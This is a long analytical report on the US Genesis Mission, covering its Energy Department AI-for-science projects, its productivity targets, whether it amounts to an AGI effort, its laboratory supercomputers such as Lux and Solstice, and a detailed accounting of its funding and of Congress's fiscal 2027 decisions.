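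|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofit organizations | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |

Companies are the largest group of participants but lead only 7% of the projects, while universities lead about 60%. In the AI industry, by contrast, a few companies do most of the leading work. Most of the awards are for "Phase I" projects by small teams. "Phase II" projects are for larger teams, which must include a national laboratory, a company and a university or other nonprofit. Selected teams must still negotiate with the department, which can withdraw before it issues any money.

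On October 8 it announced 12 more Phase II projects and six more Phase I projects. It put the total at 297, one more than the two announcements add up to.

The largest project is Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads with three other national laboratories, universities and companies. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reported that it will receive $60 million over three years, which depends on Congress providing the money, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026). The team wants AI agents to coordinate the engineering, licensing, manufacturing and construction of nuclear reactors under human supervision. The agents run simulations based on validated nuclear software and draw on decades of research data.

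The Prometheus team has unusually specific targets. It wants to speed up design and licensing work tenfold and manufacturing threefold, and so help the industry halve the total time it takes to deploy a reactor and cut operating costs by 50%. Those speedups could plausibly halve the total. As an invented example, suppose a reactor takes ten years, with four for design and licensing, two for manufacturing and four for construction. The first stage would shrink to about five months and the second to eight months, for a total of just over five years. Construction would then take up almost 80% of the time, so further large savings would have to come from construction, for which the team has no comparable target. Regulators also have to approve each design, and they may not work ten times faster even if the applicants do.

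Argonne National Laboratory, one of the partners, lists some early milestones. The team has created what it calls the first digital twin of an operating nuclear reactor, a computer model that mirrors the real machine's behavior. It has also shown that AI can control a simulated small reactor, and has installed AI-designed hardware in a working test reactor. Much of this work probably began before the award, since Idaho was already developing digital twins.

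A second project applies the same technique to fusion. A team led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a digital twin of SPARC, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). SPARC is the company's tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses powerful magnets to hold a gas so hot that its atoms fuse. The aim is to get more energy from fusion than operators put into heating the gas. Experiments on such a machine are expensive and can damage it, because the gas can escape the magnets' control in a fraction of a second. With a good digital twin, operators could test settings on a computer first and look for ways the machine might fail.

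The project is also a good test of what the public gets from these partnerships. In the fusion challenge, the department wants shared models that would help the whole American fusion industry. A digital twin of one company's machine would contribute to that if the team shares its methods and data. Otherwise, it would mainly help the company. The Institute for Progress raised this concern about Genesis in general. It wants federally funded scientists to learn from industry and use its resources, and warns against simply handing companies money, data and expertise.

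Some of the small projects are easier to judge than the large ones. Brookhaven National Laboratory is working with the company Infleqtion on sensors that use extremely cold atoms to measure very precisely. These sensors rarely work outside specialized laboratories because an expert has to keep adjusting dozens of settings as conditions drift. The researchers want AI to make the adjustments, and their first targets include calibrating a sensor in minutes instead of hours and at least doubling the signal-to-noise ratio. In a year or two, anyone with access to the results should be able to tell whether they succeeded.

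The department also advertises work that predates the mission. Its challenges page mentions MALA, software for predicting how electrons behave in materials. Sandia National Laboratories developed it with a German research center, and it won a prize in 2023. The department reasonably says only that it will include MALA in the platform, but the example shows why a list of impressive results is poor evidence of what Genesis has added.

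### Doubling the productivity of science

The department's ten-year doubling target is more specific than anything in the order, where Trump wrote only that Genesis would "multiply the return" on public investment in research. Officials describe the target differently. Gil told an Amazon Web Services event in June that the aim was to double "the productivity and impact of America's trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). In July the White House wrote of doubling "America's R&D output".

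These are different goals. Productivity is output divided by inputs, such as money or researchers' time. If spending on research grew by 3% a year after inflation, it would be about 34% higher after ten years, so doubling output over that time would raise productivity by only 49%. Doubling productivity in ten years would require it to rise by about 7.2% every year. "Impact" is a third goal, and presumably refers to what research does for people's lives.

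No official has publicly explained how to measure any of these, or from what starting point. Nextgov/FCW described the possible measures of progress as "myriad". Of these, Gil stressed the creation of powerful AI models designed for science, but a model is a tool for research and doesn't measure how much research gets done. The order comes closest to setting a measure where it requires Wright's annual report to cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". Counting publications would be the easiest method and probably the worst, since AI makes it much quicker to write a paper whether or not it contains a discovery.

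If American science did become twice as productive by 2035, it would also be very hard to work out how much of the change was due to Genesis, because companies fund most of the trillion dollars and would be using AI in their research anyway. A smaller goal, such as doubling the productivity of the department's own laboratories, would be much easier to test. In a letter to the department's science advisory committee, Gil asked for a ten-year roadmap for Genesis by July 2026, which would be a natural place to define the goal more carefully.

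### One goal or 26

In July 2026, shortly before the first awards, the Institute for Progress objected to Trump's comparison because "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26". The institute supports the program, and it wants Congress to give the Energy Department more money for Genesis once the department can say clearly what that money will achieve.

The think tank argues, in part, that the department has taken on two different jobs. One is to speed up the cleanup of nuclear waste, which requires the people at Savannah River who know the waste, their records and one suitable supercomputer. The other is to build a platform for scientists in every field, which requires connecting data, computers and robotic laboratories across the country. The think tank doubts the department can do both well, especially without much more money, and wants it to choose between them.

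It also warns that the money may be spread too thinly. Some organizations have found that bringing AI into a single new area of research costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Janelia, a research campus in Virginia with a budget of about $100 million a year, recently decided to devote itself entirely to using AI to understand the brain of one transparent fish. By that standard, 26 areas is a lot for one department. A shorter list with numerical targets would also be easier to defend in Congress. If the aim is cheaper electricity, for instance, the department should say how much cheaper.

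The think tank admits that a shorter list would carry political risk, because some laboratories would lose out and members of Congress from their states might turn against the program. It suggests protecting the laboratories' existing grants and letting all of them compete for the remaining priorities. The politics may well explain why the original list was so long, since almost every laboratory can find its own work on it. Rather than shorten the list, the department expanded it to 33 within weeks.

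Gil sees the mission's breadth as part of its purpose. At a supercomputing conference in November, he and the directors of two national laboratories declined to tie the mission's success to any single achievement, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. He said that shared tools should help researchers in many fields, and that some fields would move faster than others. He wants to give scientists so much computing power that only their imagination and ability limit them, and has called the result "an internet of science". If Genesis is like the internet, its long list of uses is not a weakness, because nobody can know in advance which ones will succeed.

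He also told FedScoop that "in a year, a lot got done" and described the program as well run and collaborative. He acknowledged that upgrades to scientific instruments were not finished. He rejected reports that his office was diverting money to Genesis from the rest of the department's research budget, which Zhang (2026) raised concerns about in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

Gil's argument defends the platform well but the challenges less well. Officials don't need to choose 33 problems for a shared tool. If the challenges are meant to focus effort, as Trump's order suggests, the Institute for Progress is right that there are too many. Gil's comparison with the internet fits the program better than Trump's comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders were not trying to be useful to physicists in general.

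Genesis has one goal that resembles the atomic bomb in this respect. Under an initiative called Quantum Genesis, the department wants a quantum computer capable of useful scientific work by 2028. The Institute for Progress cites this as a clear challenge, since people will be able to tell whether the machine exists. But the institute advises the department not to concentrate on quantum computing, which so far has few practical uses.

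## Is the Genesis Mission an attempt to build AGI?

Judging by its stated aims and what the laboratories have done so far, the Genesis Mission is not an attempt to build AGI. The scientific models, AI agents and robotic laboratories in Trump's order are all tools for research. The models are supposed to be "domain-specific", so each would be good at one field, such as materials or plasma physics. The commissioners, by contrast, wanted a system that would beat the best people at everything.

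The section of the order that establishes the Genesis Mission describes it as an effort to "accelerate the application of AI" to scientific discovery, and none of the tasks Trump gave Wright is to build a general model. The statement of purpose is broader. In the Federal Register text, Trump wrote there that Genesis would combine the country's research resources "to achieve dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", which someone who wanted to build AGI at a national laboratory could quote. The Department of Energy hasn't since added the task of building a general model. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests money for supercomputers, partnerships with companies and progress toward a useful quantum computer.

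Oak Ridge calls its latest machine an "SI+HPC" supercomputer, but that only means AI and high-performance computing.

### Running an accelerator and being an accelerator scientist

One of the original 26 challenges was to make particle accelerators work better. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California leads a Genesis project called the Multi-Office particle Accelerator Team, or MOAT (Jamison, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026). Accelerators are a good example of the difference between the two aims because their operators do one task that suits AI very well and many that are much harder to automate.

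An accelerator uses electric fields to push particles such as electrons to very high speeds, and magnets to steer and focus them into a beam. Operators adjust many settings, and the best values drift as the equipment warms up. To build a simple AI system for this job, engineers train a model on the machine's past records to predict the beam's width and position from the settings. A program then searches for settings that should give a narrower beam, tries the most promising ones within safe limits, adds the measured results to the records, and repeats the process.

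A laboratory can easily tell whether such a system works. If the model cuts the time operators need to prepare the beam for a new experiment from four hours to 20 minutes, the laboratory can run more experiments on the same machine, which is the kind of gain Genesis aims for.

In a single week, an accelerator scientist might tune the beam, work out why it disappeared after a repair, sketch a design for the next machine, turn down a colleague's request for beam time and explain to a committee why the laboratory needs more money. When the beam disappears, she might suspect a faulty sensor while everyone else blames a magnet. The tuning model can't help with the other tasks, and engineers would probably have to retrain it even to tune a different accelerator.

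A general model would need to reason about unfamiliar faults, plan over months and deal with people to do her whole job. To meet the commission's definition of AGI, it would also have to do everyone else's job better than the best human, including that of the lawyer who checks the laboratory's contracts.

Many practical systems fall between these extremes. Researchers can take a general language model that a company has already trained, let it read the accelerator's logbooks and write code, and give it the tuning model as a tool. The combined system would do more of the scientist's work than the tuning model alone, but its general abilities would come from the company's training, and the laboratory would mostly be adding knowledge of accelerators. If the project succeeded, the United States would have a better accelerator but not necessarily a better general model.

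This distinction could matter less as general models improve. A good enough one might tune the beam without any specialized model, making many of the scientific models Genesis plans to train unnecessary. The Institute for Progress expects off-the-shelf language models to fall short for the challenges, many of which will need custom models, but it also sees Genesis as a chance to learn how to compare the two for a given use. Even if general models proved better for every use, the Energy Department would be using them rather than building them.

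### The laboratories' new supercomputers

A government can change its plans faster than its equipment, so it also matters what the laboratories could do if they were told to build AGI. The department has announced four large, relevant machines, two at Oak Ridge and two at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The power figures are rough estimates that assume about two kilowatts for each Blackwell or AMD chip and up to three for each newer Vera Rubin chip, including its share of the rest of the machine and the cooling.

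| Machine | Main AI chips | Estimated power | Planned date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux (Oak Ridge) | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | 8 megawatts | Early 2026 | Open to users since mid-November |
| Discovery (Oak Ridge) | AMD MI430X | No estimate | 2028 | Not yet delivered |
| Equinox (Argonne) | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 20 megawatts | First half of 2026 | No public sign that it has opened |
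| Solstice (Argonne) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell, since changed to Vera Rubin | 200 to 300 megawatts | None given | Planned |

Lux is the only one that was clearly working. It ranked 14th on the November 2026 Top500 list of supercomputers, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). That ranking understates its capacity for AI, because the Top500 test requires the very precise arithmetic that scientists need for simulations, while AI models can be trained with much less precise numbers. Lux reached about 0.22 exaflops on the test, or 0.22 billion billion calculations a second. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux, gives a peak of 20 exaflops for AI training.

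The same difference explains a claim about Solstice. After Wright described the machine at a conference in May 2026, gentic.news reported that it would deliver 5,000 exaflops, "five times the entire TOP500 list combined". That comes to 50 petaflops per chip (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop), which is plausible only for the least precise arithmetic. So the report almost certainly compares speeds on two different kinds of calculation. Solstice would still be very large, with about 25 times as many chips as Lux.

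The Department of Energy expected delivery of Equinox in 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Argonne hoped to have it running by the middle of the year, but in May people were still setting it up. Lux was late too. Oak Ridge had planned to install it in early 2026, though TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reasonably points out that a delay of a few months is common for a machine this size. Lux still went from announcement to first users in just over a year.

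### Who pays, and who gets to use them

The department credits that speed to its "public-private partnership model". The department traditionally bought its large supercomputers through a long competition, paid for them and divided the computing time among researchers. Under the new model, a company pays part of the cost and gets part of the machine. The department told MeriTalk that this would cut the time to build a supercomputer from years to months. Lux and Discovery together involve more than $1 billion of public and private money. However, Wright described Discovery as the product of a competitive procurement, so the new model applies mainly to Lux.

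AMD, which makes Lux's chips, is co-investing with the department. HPE, which built the servers, contributed $37 million in kind, according to TechRadar. Oak Ridge operates the machine, and half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to Genesis. (A node-hour is one server with eight AI chips running for an hour.) The other half is for AMD and paying customers. AMD will use some of its time for development and testing and offer some to new partners. Customers have to buy at least 175,000 node-hours for a six-month period, enough to keep about 40 nodes running constantly.

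TechRadar describes the result as a national laboratory system that "doubles as a commercial AI cloud", with its chip supplier as a tenant. This was probably a good deal for the department, which got a working machine quickly without paying for all of it. But half of the first supercomputer for a supposed second Manhattan Project is available for rent.

Three of the Genesis projects on Lux show what the other half is for. One uses AI agents to design a fusion pilot plant, considering from the start how people or robots would maintain it. Another produces custom models for materials problems, such as the fine structure of 3D-printed alloys. The third forecasts river flow and water temperature weeks to years ahead to help power plants in the Tennessee Valley. These are sensible uses for a science program, and none involves training a general model.

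The arrangements for Argonne's machines are much less clear. Verdict reported that both would be on Argonne's campus, and that companies would take part in Solstice and suggest uses for it. In an undated note, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood thought it unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be, or exactly what research it was for. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the rejected $1.2 billion budget request was meant to support Lux, Equinox and Solstice. If Congress doesn't provide the money another way, the companies will have to pay for more of Solstice or the department may have to wait for it.

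### Could the laboratories train a frontier model?

Verdict also reported that Nvidia and its partners designed Equinox and Solstice for training and running "large-scale frontier models". That may be true of the chips and software, but whether the systems are suited to that work also depends on their size.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, a frontier model released in July 2025. Each of Lux's chips can do up to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the format developers use for training. Developers never get the full speed. Assuming they get a third of it, training Grok 4 on Lux's chips would take about 83 million chip-hours (3 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds).

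Genesis gets 1.75 million node-hours a year on Lux, or 14 million chip-hours. At that rate, a training run on the scale of Grok 4 would take about six years. If the department used all of Lux for the run without a break, it would take almost two and a half years. On Equinox's 10,000 chips, which are about as fast as Lux's, it would take nearly a year.

With 100,000 chips of the same speed, Solstice could train a 2025 frontier model in about five weeks, and the newer chips now planned for it should be faster. The department would have to build Solstice at full size and give it over to one project. The companies will have moved past such models by then, as they already had by late 2026. They also need a great deal of computing for the many experiments that come before a final training run.

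TechRadar notes that researchers have already trained models with a trillion parameters on Frontier, an older Oak Ridge supercomputer. But the number of parameters only measures a model's size, and a big model that has seen little data, or had little training afterward, can be useless. Researchers can learn a lot about running huge models from brief tests, but that is far from building a model that matches the companies' best products.

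In October 2025 Amazon said that Project Rainier, the data centers it was building for the AI company Anthropic, already contained almost 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. That is about 125 times as many chips as Lux has and 35 times as many as Lux and Equinox combined, but a Trainium2 chip does about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly a quarter of the speed of Lux's chips. Rainier was therefore about 30 times as fast as Lux in total. Solstice, with its original Blackwell chips, would have been roughly three-quarters as fast as Rainier was in 2025.

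The gap in electricity is similar. Oracle and the developer Crusoe planned a data center for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, with a capacity of about 1,200 megawatts. By the estimates above, that is 150 times what Lux uses and four to six times what Solstice would use. Companies have kept building since they announced these projects, so the gap was probably wider by the end of 2026.

The laboratories may find experienced people harder to get than computing power. The Institute for Progress finds that private companies often have more talent, money and computing power than federal researchers. The national laboratories have excellent physicists and people who know how to run enormous computers, but most people who have trained a frontier model work for the companies. The institute suggests that the department may do better to coordinate and reduce the risks of others' work than to try to lead in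 computing alone.

Gil said in December that the laboratories would adapt existing models with specialist knowledge and their own data rather than build leading models independently, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). This is probably the most direct evidence on whether Genesis is an AGI project, because Gil runs it.

### Where the general models come from

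If the laboratories aren't going to build leading models, they have to get them from someone else. Genesis has agreements with several of the companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's is a multi-year partnership in areas such as energy and biology. According to Jamison, the company provides AI tools and experts who help researchers connect its models to scientific data and instruments. Some of the agreements are loose, and Oracle's, for example, isn't binding.

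Nvidia seems to be more widely involved than any single developer of frontier models. It takes part in more than 170 of the small projects and all 14 of the large ones, well over half of the total. Nvidia says it also supplies open models for science, including the Apollo family for weather forecasting, fluid dynamics and structural mechanics. Another open model, described by gentic.news, shows how adaptation works. Its developers trained it on 1.5 million physics papers and then on 100,000 papers about fusion.

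Gil hopes to depend less on the companies' proprietary models. He estimated that about 75% of the tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) used by the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers would have to come from open models to keep costs down. With an open-weight model, the department can keep its own copy, so a company can't withdraw it or raise its price. The department saves less if it pays a provider to run the model, as Gil expects, but it can still switch providers.

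This plan is awkward because House investigators had found no competitive American model of this kind. The department can use models from Nvidia or from Arcee, its partner on Genesis-Science-1. But a laboratory handling nuclear secrets seems unlikely to want to rely on Chinese models, even if they were the best it could download. Researchers would presumably still go to the big American companies for the hardest quarter or so of the work.

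Genesis is a national AI project in the sense that the government coordinates laboratories across the country and decides which scientific problems to work on. But the most capable part of the system comes from private companies such as OpenAI, which decide what to build next and would be building it without Genesis. The Department of Energy is a valued customer and partner, but it can't set the goals for their models.

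Dependence on companies wouldn't by itself rule out an AGI project, since Kuiken expected the commission's program to work through contracts with AI companies too. The important difference is that his contracts would fund the creation of a more general model, while Genesis researchers use companies' existing models for work on fusion, rivers and magnets.

### Could Genesis bring AGI closer anyway?

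Some people would object that the stated aim isn't very important, because a program can speed up AGI even if that isn't its goal. Genesis might do this in a few ways.

The Genesis Mission could make AI development cheaper. Its challenges include better microelectronics, more nuclear power, a stronger electricity grid and faster construction of data centers, all of which would help companies that want to train larger models. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* recounts an argument by Wright and Nvidia's Ian Buck that American leadership in AI depends on leadership in energy. But new reactors and chip designs take years to reach the market, and they would benefit every kind of computing, so this would be a fairly indirect way to pursue AGI.

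A stronger argument is that Genesis pays for research agents, AI systems that plan experiments, run them and learn from the results. Nvidia, for example, is working with Argonne on a system that reduces the time for materials simulations, data collection and reporting from weeks to days, according to EconoTimes. Many people who expect AGI soon think that AI will increasingly do the work of AI researchers, with better models speeding up the research that produces the next ones. If the methods Genesis develops also work for experiments on AI models, a program aimed at fusion might also help build AGI.

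The Genesis Mission could speed up AI development, but I think this effect is easy to overstate. A faster way to test alloys doesn't improve AI models, except through better hardware. The mission's methods might transfer to AI research, but AI companies don't need Genesis to show them how to automate their own research. They have more computing power than Genesis and a direct financial reason to do it.

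The companies might learn more from the laboratories' data and scientists. Members of the Genesis consortium get access to the department's data, expertise and facilities in return for their contributions. Experiments can also show whether an AI's answer was right. If a model proposes a convincing theory about why a magnet loses its strength, a laboratory can test it by making the magnet and measuring it. This feedback is valuable for training general models because it's hard to get from text on the internet. How much of it companies can use depends on the agreements. Trump told Wright to set clear rules on data use and on who owns the results, and rules that are generous to the companies would do more to advance AGI than anything else in the order.

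In that case Genesis would be helping several competing companies, which is still different from running a project to build AGI. A change of aim would probably show up in how the department uses its machines. If it reserved Solstice for months to train one general model, or made automating AI research one of its challenges, it would be much harder to describe Genesis as only a science program.

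## How much money does the Genesis Mission have, and how much of it is new?

Officials have announced more than $7.5 billion for the Genesis Mission, with over $5 billion from federal agencies and about $2.5 billion from companies and other partners. Very little of this is clearly new federal money. The best candidate is $265 million from the reconciliation law of July 2025, which Congress passed more than four months before Trump created the mission. Most of the rest is money that agencies already had, money that Congress has yet to provide, or computing time from companies.

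These figures are hard to check because Genesis has no single budget. For fiscal 2027, Trump requested money for a new office that would support the mission but, as the Institute for Progress's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* points out, not directly for the mission itself. The table lists the main sums that officials and reporters have connected with Genesis.

| Sum | Where it comes from | Date | Status | Overlap |
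|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | Reconciliation law, for civilian AI research | July 2025 | Appropriated | Probably paid for part of the $320 million |
| $115 million | Reconciliation law, for the nuclear weapons agency | July 2025 | Appropriated | May have paid for part of the $320 million |
| Over $320 million | Reconciliation law and the Energy Department's regular budget | December 2025 | Awarded | Includes some of the $265 million above |
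| $293 million | Six Energy Department offices | March 2026 | Offered to applicants | Paid for the July selections |
| Over $250 million | Energy Department | July 2026 | Teams selected | Part of the $293 million |
| $159 million | Energy Department | October 2026 | Teams selected | May include some of the $293 million |
| Over $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | July 2026 | Promised | Appears to include the July selections |
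| $1 billion | Joint research program with Japan | June 2026 | Promised | Unclear |
| Over $800 million | Companies, nonprofits and philanthropies | July 2026 | Promised | Early count of the $2.5 billion |
| About $2.5 billion | Companies and other partners | November 2026 | Promised, much of it in kind | Replaces the $800 million |
| $1.2 billion | President's request for fiscal 2027 | April 2026 | Requested; both chambers refused | Not money |
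| About $467.8 million | Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | November 2026 | Proposed ceiling | A limit on spending, not an extra sum |

Adding up the table's rows would count some money more than once, because several rows show the same dollars at different stages. None of the rows shows what the government has spent. An award is a commitment to pay a team as it does the work, so the money leaves the Treasury over months or years.

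### What the Energy Department has awarded

The first Genesis awards, in December 2025, totaled more than $320 million. The Department of Energy's announcement, reprinted in insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), attributed the money to the reconciliation law "and other DOE appropriations". *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that most of it went to the national laboratories. Argonne, for example, got $30 million for a consortium that develops AI models for science.

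Even if the department had put the entire $265 million from the reconciliation law into these awards, it would have needed at least $55 million from its regular budget. If it used only the $150 million for civilian research, it needed at least $170 million from that budget. The Institute for Progress found that most of the money for the first awards and the later call for proposals came from regular appropriations. Some of it had been supporting similar work at the department's Office of Science, which funds basic research, and some came from funds that laboratories set aside for their own research ideas.

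The department announced another "over $320 million" in funding on March 27, 2026, separate from the Genesis total. It was for 217 ordinary research projects at universities and companies, in fields such as materials science and nuclear and particle physics (Department of Energy, 2026).

The $293 million call for proposals opened the same month. Jamison puts the exact figure at $293.76 million and says six offices took part, including the Office of Science and those for nuclear energy, electricity and environmental cleanup. Under Genesis, then, offices with their own missions were to put part of their money into a common competition. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that small "Phase I" projects would get $500,000 to $750,000 each, and larger "Phase II" projects $6 million to $15 million over three years.

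In July the department put over $250 million into the first 278 projects, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). That figure roughly fits the published award sizes. The Prometheus nuclear project accounts for $60 million, four times the maximum that Liu reported for a large project. If the other 277 were all small, they would cost between about $139 million and $208 million, for a total of $199 million to $268 million. The newsletter also describes Prometheus as about a fifth of the total, which would put the total nearer $300 million.

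The department says the October awards are worth about $159 million. They went to 12 large projects and six small ones, so the large ones must average about $13 million, near the top of the range. The two rounds together come to at least $409 million, well over the $293 million in the original call. The department probably counted later years of the large projects, which Congress hasn't funded yet, as is the case with Prometheus.

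The December, July and October awards total roughly $730 million to $780 million, the best available measure of what the Energy Department itself has committed to Genesis. That is about 9% of the Office of Science's annual budget, but the department will spread the payments over several years. Teams with small projects have until December 17, 2026, to apply for large ones, so the total could soon grow if there is money to pay for them.

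### What is in the $5 billion?

The White House release that announced the $5 billion gives no breakdown by agency or year. It describes the contributions as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. A funding opportunity is a call for proposals, which an agency may not end up funding. Most of the datasets and facilities already exist. NASA's telescope archives and the Department of Veterans Affairs' health records are very useful to AI researchers, but the government doesn't have to spend their full value again to share them with Genesis. The release doesn't state whether the $5 billion includes a dollar value for them.

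AIP gives figures for some of the agencies. The Pentagon said it was "on track" to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman estimated that his agency would contribute over $100 million in the next few years. With the Energy Department's $250 million, these amounts come to about $1.85 billion, which leaves over $3 billion unexplained.

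The Pentagon's $1.3 billion, the largest item in this breakdown, is also one of the least certain, because it comes from a fiscal year for which Congress has not passed a full budget. If the Pentagon gets the money and spends it as planned, it will contribute more to Genesis than the Energy Department has awarded so far. That would also change the mission's character, since some of the Pentagon's Genesis work is on weapons components.

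Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the government would draw the money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). He also said that overall federal research funding was set to decline in 2027. He compared the administration's plans to the period after the Second World War, when Vannevar Bush, a science adviser to President Franklin Roosevelt, laid the groundwork for today's system of government-funded research. But Bush called for more investment in science (Riddle, 2026, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*), so the comparison fits the plans' ambition better than their funding.

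Redirected money can still be useful. The platform could save several agencies from paying for separate AI tools that do much the same thing. Agencies could also combine data they hold separately, such as the health, chemical and biological data for the chronic disease challenge. If Genesis achieved this, Kratsios could reasonably claim that the same money was doing more good, but not that the government was investing $5 billion more in science.

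The Energy Department launched a $1 billion program with two Japanese ministries in June 2026 to work on subjects such as robotic laboratories, fusion and quantum technology, according to Potomac Officers Club. The $1 billion covers the joint effort, so it can't all be counted as American spending.

### The companies' $2.5 billion

Companies and other partners make their commitments through the Genesis Mission Consortium, a membership group that the department set up for this purpose. In July the department announced commitments of more than $800 million. By late November the figure was about $2.5 billion, and the number of nongovernment members had risen from about 40 to around 70, according to FedScoop. The $2.5 billion almost certainly includes the commitments announced in July.

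The Department of Energy (2026) listed the July contributions as computing time and credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. It gave no figure for the direct funding, which is the only part the department could spend freely. Google contributed $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits.

An in-kind commitment is hard to value. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company gives a laboratory tokens that would sell for $10 million at its normal prices and cost the company $4 million to serve. The company gives up $4 million, plus any sales it would have made to the laboratory. The laboratory saves $10 million only if it would otherwise have bought that many tokens at that price. It probably wouldn't have, since Gil wants about three-quarters of the laboratories' use to come from cheaper open models. The contribution is worth even less if researchers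 don't use the credits before they expire.

The commitments still have value. Gil has complained about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity, and companies can fill some of it much faster than Congress can. But universities can't pay graduate students in tokens, so the $2.5 billion is better understood as a large amount of access to AI than as a budget half the size of the federal one.

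### The fiscal 2027 request

The administration's biggest attempt to get more money for Genesis came in its fiscal 2027 budget, when it asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The Department of Energy had created the office in a November 2025 reorganization, and Congress had never funded it. The department said the office would oversee Genesis, but the request was mostly about the AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne.

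In the same request, the administration proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1,111.2 million from fiscal 2026, according to the Department of Energy's table. Subtracting this from the $1.2 billion for the new office leaves a net rise of about $89 million. The overview in the department's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts the cut at $1,101.2 million, which would make the net rise about $99 million, but that figure is the difference from fiscal 2025 and seems to come from the wrong column.

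The net change also depends on whether the previous year's total includes $150 million that Congress moved to the Office of Science from the 2021 infrastructure law (Mondaq, *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Energy Funding Bill*, 2026). This transfer is separate from the $150 million in the reconciliation law.

| Starting point | Office of Science before | Requested for 2027 | Cut | Net change with the new office |
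|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | $8,240.0 million | $7,138.8 million | $1,101.2 million | +$98.8 million |
| Fiscal 2026 | $8,250.0 million | $7,138.8 million | $1,111.2 million | +$88.8 million |
| Fiscal 2026 with the infrastructure money | $8,400.0 million | $7,138.8 million | $1,261.2 million | −$61.2 million |

So the administration proposed either a rise of about 1% in the two offices' combined budget or a slightly smaller cut. Neither would keep up with normal inflation.

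This explains why the House Science Committee's staff described the money as a reallocation. Their background paper for a hearing with Wright, *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), states that $1.2 billion for the Office of Science "was reallocated" to the new office. The two amounts are nearly equal, and Under Secretary Gil oversees both offices. Including three smaller offices that report to him, the staff put the total increase at $116 million.

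According to Zhang, however, the administration planned to take the $1.2 billion from money that Congress had already provided in the 2021 law for hydrogen hubs, which are regional networks for making and using hydrogen fuel. This was why it did not appear in the department's headline total. The plan fits the wider request for energy and water programs, which relied on $4.917 billion of unspent infrastructure money, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

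Both accounts can be true if "reallocated" refers to priorities rather than the legal origin of each dollar. The administration wanted Congress to provide $1.1 billion less for the Office of Science and to let the department spend old hydrogen money on AI, including the supercomputer. Under either account, the $1.2 billion was not new to the department.

The cuts would also have fallen unevenly. The Office of Science's computing program would have lost only 1% of its budget, while biological and environmental research would have lost 54%, or $458 million, and the research budget for particle physics would have fallen by about 17%. Fusion research would have grown by 7%, but a large cut to ITER, an international reactor project in France, would have shrunk the fusion budget overall. Besides moving computing work from one office to another, the administration wanted to spend less on climate,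 biology, materials and physics, and more on AI machines that researchers in some of those fields might use.

### What Congress did with the request

House appropriators rejected both halves of the plan in their fiscal 2027 bill, leaving the new office unfunded and giving the Office of Science about $8.53 billion. The House Science Committee calls this a $275 million increase, while the House Appropriations Committee calls it $125 million. The difference is the same $150 million of infrastructure money. Biological and environmental research would lose $54 million instead of $458 million, and the computing program would gain $59 million.

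The appropriators named Genesis among the AI efforts that the extra money would support. They also asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs, according to a June newsletter from the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). That was a reasonable request, given how little the department had published. They were willing to support Genesis through the existing Office of Science, but not to set up a separate budget for it at the expense of other research.

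The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, released in November, would give the whole Energy Department $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. FedScoop reports that the committee recommended a ceiling of roughly $467.8 million for Genesis across three of the department's offices. This is about 39% of what the White House requested for the new office, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the ceiling only limits how much of the three offices' funding the department may spend on Genesis. It adds nothing to their totals, and it would keep Genesis from taking too much from their other work.

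Even the ceiling was only a proposal in mid-November, and the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when its members would debate the drafts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Representative Chuck Fleischmann, a Tennessee Republican, had told a conference in October that he expected the energy and water bill to pass before December 11.

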